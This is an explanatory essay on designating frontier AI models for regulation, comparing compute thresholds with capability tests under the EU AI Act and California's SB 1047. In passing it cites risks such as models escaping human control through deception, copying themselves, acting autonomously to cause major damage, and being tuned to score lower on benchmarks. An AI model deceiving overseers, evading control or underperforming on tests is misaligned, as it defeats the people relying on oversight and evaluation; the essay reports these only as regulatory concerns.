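# Designating frontier and systemic-risk AI models by their capabilities

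## What it means to regulate an AI model by its capabilities

A capability trigger is a legal test that applies duties to an AI model because of what the model can do. The more common input trigger applies duties because of what went into the model, usually computing power or money. In the early 2020s, a few companies began to sell general-purpose AI models, which competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Lawmakers wanted extra duties (safety testing, incident reports, protection against theft) for the few models that might cause large-scale harm, so they needed a rule to identify them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines its strictest class of models by capability but accepts computing power as provisional evidence. California's SB 1047 shifted its criteria from dangerous capabilities to computing power and cost before the governor vetoed the bill the same year.

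### Counting compute and testing models

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts as the model works through data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one NVIDIA A100, a processor common in AI data centres, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week, at 312 trillion operations a second. Reaching the AI Act's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP would take some 53,000 of those weeks, or 5,300 processors running at full speed for ten weeks. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed, not the total operations used in training, so confusing the two when drafting a law would change what it regulates.

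Most training compute goes into pre-training, the long first run on a large body of data. Fine-tuning and other improvements come afterwards. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning uses around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from a small robotics model. These percentages understate the importance of the later work, because improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

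A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for instance, is a set of graduate-level science questions on which each model gets a percentage score. A capability evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do. It may be a benchmark, a week in which security specialists try to get the model to break into a practice network, or a trial that compares novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine. Elicitation means the prompting, tools and amount of computing power that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. For example, a model that fails a programming task on a single attempt may pass if testers let it run its code and try again. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) warns that scores often depend heavily on such settings, and that the settings in tests often differ from those in real products.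 A score therefore means little in law unless the rule also specifies how testers must obtain it.

### What a trigger can measure, and what follows from it

After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible triggers for regulation into four kinds, each with a precedent in older law. A trigger can be based on inputs, such as compute or training cost, much as American clean-air rules require a permit from chemical plants that emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year. It can be based on capabilities, such as a model's score at finding software vulnerabilities, much as children's products are tested in laboratories against a lead limit of 100 parts per million. It can be based on reach, as in the EU's rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly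 users. Or it can be based on the developer's characteristics, such as revenue or headcount, as in the American labour law that exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from some record-keeping.

They advise starting from the purpose of the rule. A legislator who wants to protect start-ups can exempt small firms, while one who worries about misuse should look at test results. They advise against triggers based on general features of the developer, such as its size or revenue, and their reasons are persuasive. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, built highly influential models, and Anthropic and OpenAI are also small by headcount. A revenue test would also cover an industrial giant that is only trying the technology out. A trigger based on reach, the number of people who use a model, suits concerns about widespread dependence, but that number exists only after release, and a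 developer who lets anyone download a model may never learn it. A capability trigger suits concerns about misuse best, but a model can't be tested until it exists, which is too late to impose a duty to protect the training run from theft.

Whatever the trigger measures, the legislator must also decide what happens when a model meets it. One option is a class that applies automatically. Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and his successor revoked, reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so only the count could be disputed. Another option is a rebuttable presumption, which places a model in the class based on one fact but lets the developer prove that it does not belong there. A third is individual designation, where an official decides, with reasons, that a particular model belongs in the class, so the authority has to prove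 the case. An automatic class suits capability badly, because capability can seldom be measured in a way that everyone accepts.

### Why legislators chose compute

Lawmakers chose training compute in large part because it can be estimated before training begins. A large training run ties up thousands of processors, so developers plan it carefully and can tell early whether the law will apply to them. Compute is also easy to calculate and hard to manipulate. A developer could tune a model to score lower on a particular benchmark without making it much weaker, but cutting training compute does weaken a model if the training methods stay the same. Finally, more compute costs more money. At Heim and Koessler's admittedly optimistic rental prices, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, which keeps most universities and small firms out of scope.

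None of this would matter if compute said nothing about capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, the scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, the measure of its prediction error, and lower loss tends to go with better performance on useful tasks. Ho and colleagues put a number on the link. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale and described a model's capability *C* as

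*C* = *k* · ln(*F*) + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the return on more compute and *b* stands for the quality of the methods. Their average for *k*, from three families of Meta's Llama models, is 0.168. Ten times the compute then adds about 0.39 units, a little over a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same scale. That is a real correlation, though *k* ran from 0.12 to 0.20 across only three families.

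Compute is only indirectly related to risk. Heim and Koessler say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that each link is imperfect, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They also list external checking among compute's advantages, because a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model. Such checking is still mostly a possibility. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions and finds that all of them rely on figures that developers report themselves. Bommasani and colleagues point out that an outsider can at least repeat a capability test.

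### What weakens the proxy

In the formula above, *b* changes over time. As researchers find better methods, a given capability takes less compute, so stronger models gradually fall below a threshold fixed in FLOP. It is unclear how fast this happens. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed falls sixfold a year, but their results range from no fall to fiftyfold depending on the model family. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an economic model of AI research, collects four other estimates: one by Ho and others from 2024 on 231 language models, one by Erdil and Besiroglu on image classification, and two by Gundlach and others, one based on the prices of running openly available models and the other on retraining old designs. The table converts them all to the same unit.

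| What the researchers measured | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed result | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, many benchmarks on one scale | 6× | 1–50× |
| Training compute, language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Training compute, image classification | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Compute to run a model, graduate-level science questions | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| Training compute, only gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09× | not reported |

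Tadepalli pools the four into a central rate of about 2.5× a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in two and a half years. The same tenfold drop would take about fifteen months at a rate of 6× a year, and more than 25 years at the lowest rate in the table. A legislator who wanted the statute to adjust its threshold automatically would therefore have no good rate to use.

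The lowest estimate bears directly on where a threshold goes wrong. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed modern improvements from small language models one at a time and found that most of them each cut the compute needed by less than half. They then trained Transformers, the design underlying nearly all current language models, and LSTMs, the design that preceded it, at increasing sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. They extrapolate that the move to Transformers and a later correction to the balance between model size and data account for 88% of the gains they could trace up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

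If they are right, a developer working far below the threshold does not get the full yearly efficiency gain, and small models catch up more slowly than the headline rates imply. This somewhat strengthens the case for compute thresholds, but less so for models just under the threshold, whose training runs are large enough to get most of the gain. The experiments also used models of at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the figures for large models are extrapolated.

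A fixed threshold also captures too many models as training budgets grow, including many that are no longer near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. This is a reason to raise the threshold, but better methods are a reason to lower it, and Heim and Koessler concede that the right direction is not obvious.

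Compute used at inference, the stage at which people use the finished model, weakens training-compute thresholds in a different way. A model can work through a problem at length, or produce many answers and keep the best, and so perform like one with far more training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could raise a model below a training threshold to the level of those above it, though it adds that a model of GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. Counting inference compute toward the threshold would not easily solve the problem, because the total would then depend on what each user does with the model, which the developer cannot know in advance.

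Distillation also breaks the link between training compute and capability. The developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains abilities that its own training compute doesn't account for. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate for roughly this reason. A regulator could also count the compute behind those outputs, but someone would have to trace it.

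Specialised models may never come near a general compute threshold. Biological design tools, such as those that predict the shape of a protein, generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler, and depend much more on the quality of their data. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Lowering the threshold for all models, however, would also catch ordinary business and academic work, because no compute threshold can separate that work from harmful uses. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several harmful campaigns with that of ordinary work, and found that a single academic experiment uses enough to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content.

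### The dispute over a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute only as an initial filter to pick out models for notification and closer testing. They want the test results to then determine what safeguards the developer must adopt. American environmental regulators work this way when they check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before paying for a full risk assessment. On this view, cruder measures should trigger lighter duties.

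The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her reasons: the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, risk does not rise steadily with compute, and thresholds ignore what happens once people use a model. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the modest function thresholds can serve. Both sides nonetheless accept that compute is a poor measure of risk.

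But the filter argument answers only half of the objection. The second stage can clear a harmless model that lands above the threshold, after its developer spends some time on a notification and some tests. A dangerous model below the threshold never reaches that stage. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored computing clusters and if the models that developers can train below the threshold stay harmless. The previous section bears on that last condition.

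Most later work keeps compute as a criterion but does not rely on it alone. Bommasani and colleagues advise this approach, and Ansari calls training thresholds necessary but not sufficient. In October 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published six outside studies for the AI Act, including separate studies of compute, high-impact capabilities and reach. Researchers still disagree. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some favour compute thresholds, some oppose them, and others would accept them only in combination with measures more closely tied to risk.

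Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, and expected any weakening of its link to risk to be gradual. This part of their position has aged worse than the rest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that has gone wrong, because reinforcement learning (a later form of training) and computing at the time of use have both become more important. It defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues report that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Heim and Koessler were right, however, that a first filter needs a figure that is available early, and capability tests cannot supply one. A regulator who relies on capability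 must still find the strong models below the compute threshold without testing every model.

Designating a model by its capabilities takes several steps. The legislature defines the condition that triggers designation. An authority, or sometimes the developer, chooses a test and a threshold, and then someone runs the test and judges the results. The developer assesses its own model and either notifies the regulator or argues that the model falls outside the class. If the developer stays silent or makes a mistake, the regulator can designate the model on its own initiative, and a court may then review the decision.

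## How the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities

The triggering condition is in Article 51 of the EU AI Act and depends on definitions in Article 3. The Act's recitals, numbered explanations that come before the articles, guide courts in interpreting the articles but impose no duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office.

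Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU (a "provider" in the Act) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of a model classified as having systemic risk must also test the model, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce risks at Union level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the ordinary documentation duties but from none of the extra duties. The extra duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, with fines of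 up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### From general-purpose model to systemic risk

Article 51 applies only to general-purpose AI models, so a developer must determine whether its model is general-purpose before assessing its capabilities. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. By the same reasoning, a tool that only designs proteins would fall outside Article 51 however dangerous it was.

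Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. Point (a) covers a model with high-impact capabilities, which must be judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". It applies as soon as the model qualifies, without any official decision. Point (b) covers a model whose capabilities or impact the Commission decides are equivalent to those in point (a), using criteria in Annex XIII such as the number of users. This is the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page as it stood on 27 July 2026, after the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had amended other parts of the Act.

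Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the ..." general-purpose models. The definition contains no number and does not mention danger, so a model meets it by matching the most advanced models, regardless of what its capabilities are.

The Act addresses harm in Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, such a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists many examples, including help with chemical and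 biological weapons, models that copy themselves, disinformation and discrimination. Under that recital, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach.

### Compute as evidence of capability

The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP appears only in Article 51(2), as a rebuttable presumption. If a model's training compute exceeds it, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities under Article 51(1)(a) unless the developer produces evidence that it does not.

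Below 10²⁵ FLOP the presumption no longer applies, but point (a), which does not mention compute, still does. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, and the recital calls for benchmarks and indicators to supplement it. A small model distilled from a large one using 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore has high-impact capabilities, and belongs in the class, if it matches the best models available.

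The Commission's summaries blur the legal test. Its FAQ calls point (a) the "compute threshold condition" and presents designation under point (b) as the way to cover risky models below the threshold. The guidelines state the test correctly, but a footnote adds that, for now, only compute figures can trigger the duty to notify the Commission. On that view, the developer of a model below those figures can owe all the safety duties for systemic-risk models without having to notify anyone. The Commission would have to find such a model by other means, so compute matters more in practice than the Act's text provides for.

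Recital 111 counts compute more broadly than Heim and Koessler recommended. The total covers pre-training, fine-tuning, synthetic data generation and anything else meant to improve the model before deployment, so it includes reinforcement learning and at least some of the compute used for distillation. It excludes the compute used to run the model for users after release.

### Which models are the most advanced

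Article 3(64) compares a model with "the most advanced" models, in the plural, but does not specify how many there are. On the strictest reading, a model must equal the best one in existence, while on a looser reading it need only equal the weakest member of a leading group, and the result depends on where that group ends. The guidelines are circular on this point, because they equate having high-impact capabilities with being among the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A that was online in March 2025, described the developers concerned as "a handful of companies". A year later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. They could hardly all be among the most advanced in any ordinary sense.

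The word "match" is also unclear. A model may lead in mathematics and trail in programming, and the definition doesn't specify whether a model must match the leaders in everything, in most things or in one. Outside researchers have proposed a benchmark method to the Commission, but it is not part of the law.

It is also uncertain which models belong in the comparison. The word "recorded" suggests measured results rather than rumours. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a stronger model that a company keeps to itself probably does not raise the threshold for other developers. But the Commission expects developers to notify it of some models before training has finished, so it evidently treats unreleased models as general-purpose models for the purpose of notification. The status of a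 model sold only in the United States is also unclear, because the Act defines placing on the market as supply in the EU.

According to the Commission's guidelines, the level of capability that counts as high-impact is not fixed and will change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". The Commission's questions and answers give another reason for the change, that society may adapt to more advanced models.

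It is much less clear whether an older model then leaves the class. The questions and answers suggest that it does, since they describe the class as the most advanced models "at that point in time" and say that its membership may change. The guidelines suggest that it does not, since they compare a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, treat it as the same model throughout its life, and say that its developer should keep assessing and reducing risks throughout that life. They describe a request for reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated individually because their capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a), not for a model that entered under point (a) itself and that newer models have since overtaken.

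Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, assume that new releases take older models out of the class, although the older models' risks and the places where people use them have not changed. They call this the "moving target problem".

### An example with three generations

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the Commission scores every model on one capability scale and treats any model within 10 points of the best as one of the most advanced. A developer releases models A, B and C, a year apart, with scores of 50, 65 and 80. Each is the best model when it comes out, so the threshold is 40 at A's release, 55 at B's and 70 at C's. Just after C, another company releases D, a small and efficient model that scores 52. Suppose also that any model above 45 gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon.

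| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Line at release | Above the line at release? | Above the line after C? | Presumption from compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10²⁵ | 50 | 40 | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | 1 × 10²⁶ | 65 | 55 | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | 3 × 10²⁶ | 80 | 70 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | 6 × 10²⁴ | 52 | 70 | No | No | No |

All four models can help the novice. If the comparison is repeated with each release, A falls below the line when B appears, and B does when C appears, leaving only C above it. If each model is compared only once, at its own release, A and B stay above the line, but D never enters, even though it is slightly more capable than A. The weaker model then carries the heavier duties because it is older. A fixed line at 45 would include all four models, but that would be a test for a hazardous capability, which the EU did not adopt.

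For now, the presumption obscures most of this. A and B remain above 10²⁵ FLOP however many better models follow, so their developer would have to persuade the Commission that they no longer belong in the class. If the Commission raised the figure to 5 × 10²⁵, A would lose the presumption too, and on the first reading point (a) would no longer keep it in the class. The Commission could still designate A or D under point (b), most plausibly for its impact if it had very many users. Designating either for its capabilities would be harder, because they must be equivalent to those in point (a), and on the first reading that standard rises as better models appear.

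Slow progress causes a different problem. Suppose nobody beats C for two years, while a dozen other companies each release a model that scores between 70 and 80. The number of models above the line grows from one to thirteen, although none is more capable than C. Hacker and colleagues say that during such plateaus it is entirely unclear which models count as most advanced. In this example, the answer depends only on the 10-point margin, which has no basis in the Act.

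A moving threshold can still reasonably be defended. The Commission notes in its questions and answers that the most advanced models may bring novel risks because they push the state of the art, and nobody can write a fixed test for a danger nobody has seen yet. A moving threshold also spares companies that are catching up to capabilities society has had time to adapt to. Both arguments work for unknown risks and for harms society can learn to defend against. They are weak for a harm like the biological weapon in the example, which is known in advance and which a newer model does not reduce.

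### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

The discussion so far assumes that high-impact capabilities alone are enough to put a model in the systemic-risk class. The Commission reads Article 51 this way, and the wording favours that reading, since a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions and point (a) mentions only capabilities. Recital 111 explains that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so a model that has them should count as presenting such risks. Under Recital 112 (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online guide to the Act), meeting the threshold for high-impact capabilities leads directly to a presumption of systemic risk.

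Hacker and colleagues disagree, arguing that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and that a model must also present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they say, any of the most advanced models would fall in the class, even one with near-perfect safeguards that posed no such risk. Article 52(2) gives their view some support, because it allows a developer to argue that its model, although it meets the requirement for notification, "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If capability alone decided classification, a developer could use that provision only to dispute the model's capabilities, but the Commission accepts that the provision allows other arguments too.

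But the word "exceptionally" also counts against the view that the Commission must show systemic risk in every case, because a developer would then hardly need an exception for its absence. An intermediate reading fits the whole text best. High-impact capabilities put a model in the class without the Commission having to prove anything more, and the developer can take the model out by showing that it poses no systemic risk. The guidelines come close to this reading when they state that such models "typically" present systemic risks, though not always.

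In its guidelines, however, the Commission rejects the example of near-perfect safeguards, because it thinks a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control. This seems right, since a developer could otherwise point to its safeguards to escape the duty to maintain them. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

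If systemic risk must be proved separately, the meaning of "specific" in Article 3(65) becomes important, and Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. Under the first, a risk is specific to the most advanced models only if its whole category, such as help with cyber attacks, exists nowhere else. Almost nothing would pass that test, because older models help with cyber attacks too. Under the second, the most advanced models need only have the capability behind the risk, even if weaker models share it. That would include false statements and discrimination, which ordinary text generation can produce. Under the third, a risk is specific if the most advanced models make a given harm significantly more likely or more severe.

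They would prefer the broad meaning but conclude that the third one prevails. Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, which is a matter of degree, and under recital 110, systemic risks increase with capability. An uncomfortable consequence is that if an old model and a new one give a weapon-maker about the same help, the risk is not specific to the new one and so is not systemic, however high it is. Older models would then drop out of the class because newer ones would both raise the capability threshold and stop the older models' risks from counting as systemic.

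The requirement of an impact on the Union market raises a smaller problem, because discrimination and political disinformation can do great damage without much effect on trade. Hacker and colleagues would read "market" broadly, as a space that EU law created and that includes fundamental rights, but they admit that the wording is not conclusive.

They propose separating two questions that the Act treats as one: which risks are systemic, and which developers should carry the extra duties. The law could then limit the duties openly, by compute, benchmark score, release date or company size, without implying that all other models are safe. They point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which keeps an online platform in scope if it has enough users, even when a more advanced platform opens. A release-date limit would likewise keep models A and B in the class for as long as people used them.

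### The power to change the line

The legislators expected the 10²⁵ threshold to become outdated. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to amend the thresholds and supplement benchmarks and indicators "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. "Shall" makes this a duty, but "when necessary" gives the Commission considerable discretion over when the duty arises. The drafting is also untidy, because the power covers thresholds "listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", although paragraph 1 lists none, and allows the Commission to supplement benchmarks that Article 51 never sets out.

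The Commission could use this power to raise or lower the figure, or to add a second threshold. Under Recital 111, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated risk. The recital also lets the Commission consider how a developer will release the model and how many people it may affect. The code of practice, which gives developers detailed ways to comply, cannot change the classification thresholds, according to the Commission's questions and answers.

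The European Commission says it can adapt the threshold, but Article 51 as it stood on 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10²⁵ and names no official benchmarks. Any delegated act adopted after that date would appear in the EU's Official Journal. Bertuzzi reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

Point (a) can apply before official benchmarks exist, because it requires only "appropriate" tools and methods. A developer with a strong model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore has to choose the tests and comparison models itself.

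## How California's SB 1047 dropped its hazardous-capability trigger

The EU's definition compares a model with the most advanced models, whatever it can do, while the first American attempt at a definition focused on dangerous capabilities. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a model with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts. The model also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyber attacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically; and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition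 even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

The order left the measurement to the Secretary of Commerce, who had to set the technical conditions under which developers would report to the government. Until then, developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models. Commerce had not replaced these thresholds when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the capability definition never had a working test.

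### The trigger as introduced

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California on 7 February 2024, while the order was in force. The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024, or one that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as such a model on the usual benchmarks for leading models. The definition also included a model that fell short on one specific benchmark but had similar general capability, so a developer could not avoid coverage by leaving a single skill weak.

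None of these conditions mentioned danger. Danger mattered at the next step, because a covered model escaped most of the duties if its developer could rule out a "hazardous capability". That meant the ability to be used to enable any of these harms:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- at least $500 million of damage from cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
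- at least $500 million of damage by a model that acts autonomously in ways that would violate California's Penal Code if a human did the same
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The harm also had to be "significantly more difficult" to cause without any covered model, so a new covered model that gave a weapon-maker the same help as an older one still had a hazardous capability. On Hacker and colleagues' reading of the AI Act, by contrast, the new model's risk would not count as systemic. Under SB 1047, a capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate it.

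Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, allowing for a reasonable safety margin and for later changes such as extra training, access to tools or the removal of safeguards. Alternatively, it could make the determination if the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that the bill didn't cover and that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than a model that already had a determination. A developer that made a determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, and explain its basis.

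The shortcut was weak because the relevant benchmarks measured general performance, and a model with lower scores on all of them could still be unusually good at virology. By April the bill also required that the new model have no greater general capability than the one it was compared with, but such a model could meet that requirement too.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and follow its own written safety protocol. When training ended, it had to run the tests in that protocol and could then make the determination, this time submitting its methods and results. The protocol had to state which results would be good enough and describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

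No official had to approve the developer's determination, but an unreasonable one gave no protection. A determination was unreasonable if the developer failed to consider a foreseeable risk or a weakness in its tests. A risk was foreseeable if, for example, the US AI Safety Institute or another developer of a comparable model had already identified it. Compute and general performance thus created a presumption of danger, which the developer could rebut with evidence about the particular model.

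### Changes in the Senate

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of SB 1047. Six of them show how the trigger changed.

| Version (2024) | Models covered | Exit for models without hazardous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar expected performance | Positive safety determination, which developers must consider before training |
| 20 March | Over 10²⁶ operations, or enough compute to expect what 10²⁶ would achieve in 2024 | Same |
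| 16 April | Same | Renamed "limited duty exemption", and optional before training |
| 5 June | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million | Limited duty exemption with a softer standard of proof |
| 20 June | Same, plus covered models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | None |
| 19 August | Same, but fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million | None |

The other versions date from 8 April, 30 April, 16 May, 3 July, 22 August and 3 September, the last of which went to the governor.

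The March version tied the performance test to 2024. It covered a model trained with enough compute that one could expect it to match or exceed the performance of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that year. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April, explains that this would keep powerful models in scope as training became more efficient. Unlike the EU's threshold, which rises as better models appear, this one would have stayed fixed. If training efficiency improved at Tadepalli's central rate of 2.5× a year, a developer in 2027 could reach the same performance with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The bill would therefore have covered a growing number of models, including many that were ordinary for their time.

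The test was also hard to apply. Wiener told the committee that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10²⁵ operations, so a developer would have had to compare its model with a larger one that, as far as the public knew, did not exist. The new wording also linked expected performance to the amount of compute, which left open whether the bill covered a small model distilled from a large one. The committee found the definition unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted, and Wiener promised to work on it.

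He defended starting testing at 10²⁶. He argued that average performance rises predictably with compute, and that existing models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs that much larger ones might. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year. It also argued that the bill did not cover small malicious models and burdened large responsible ones.

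The coalition's other objection did more damage to the bill. A developer has to test a model to rule out hazardous capabilities, but the bill required a determination before training, when there is no model to test. The coalition called this a "catch-22" that would stop anyone from training a frontier model. The Senate committee rightly rejected the argument, because the bill required a developer only to determine *whether* it could make a positive safety determination. The committee expected that most developers could not make one before training, in which case they would train under the safety duties and test afterwards.

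Safety advocates disagreed about how severe the listed harms should be. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, called the $500 million damage threshold "remarkably high" and doubted that preliminary testing could show whether a model would cause that much damage. It wanted a proper assessment of any model that could facilitate cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, regardless of the dollar amount. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay that also takes the risk of massive harm seriously, considers the threshold somewhat too low. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group opposed to the bill, dismissed all the listed harms as "speculative fiction". The Institute's point about testing is the most useful for a legislator. A test can show that a model finds and exploits software flaws, but the damage also depends on who uses the model and how well the victims have defended themselves.

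The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". It also changed "shall" to "may", so developers no longer had to decide before training whether their models qualified. That change left even less basis for the catch-22 objection. The exemption was still in the bill when the Senate passed it on 21 May with only one vote against, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

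### A cost threshold replaces expected performance

Wiener removed the similar-performance condition on 5 June. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that critics expected the condition to catch ever smaller models as methods improved. To reassure them further, he required the compute to cost more than $100 million as well as exceed 10²⁶ operations. Wiener said the bill now let start-ups innovate without new burdens. Supporters of regulation objected that a law limited to the largest and best-funded models would be weaker and would not last as long.

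SB 1047's $100 million threshold applied to training cost, which the developer had to calculate from average cloud prices at the start of training. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices, 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, so a model would fall outside the bill until it reached roughly 1.4 × 10²⁶. If prices halved, it would have to reach 2.9 × 10²⁶. Capable models would leave the bill's scope over time because a given capability takes fewer operations each year and each operation tends to get cheaper. The threshold would also rise with inflation from 2026.

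The same amendments made the exemption easier to obtain. Under this version, which lasted two weeks, a developer no longer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability and needed only to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had none.

### Why the exemption went

In its analysis for the next hearing, on 18 June, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave two reasons for abolishing the exemption. The committee repeated the Chamber of Commerce's catch-22 argument and agreed that assessing a model before it existed was confusing. It also reasoned that the whole bill was based on the assumption that advanced models are inherently risky above a certain amount of compute, so exempting some of them completely made little sense.

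The catch-22 argument was weaker in June than in April, because the assessment before training was now optional. Even if the committee found that assessment confusing, it could have removed only the assessment and kept the exemption for models that passed their tests after training, but it abolished both.

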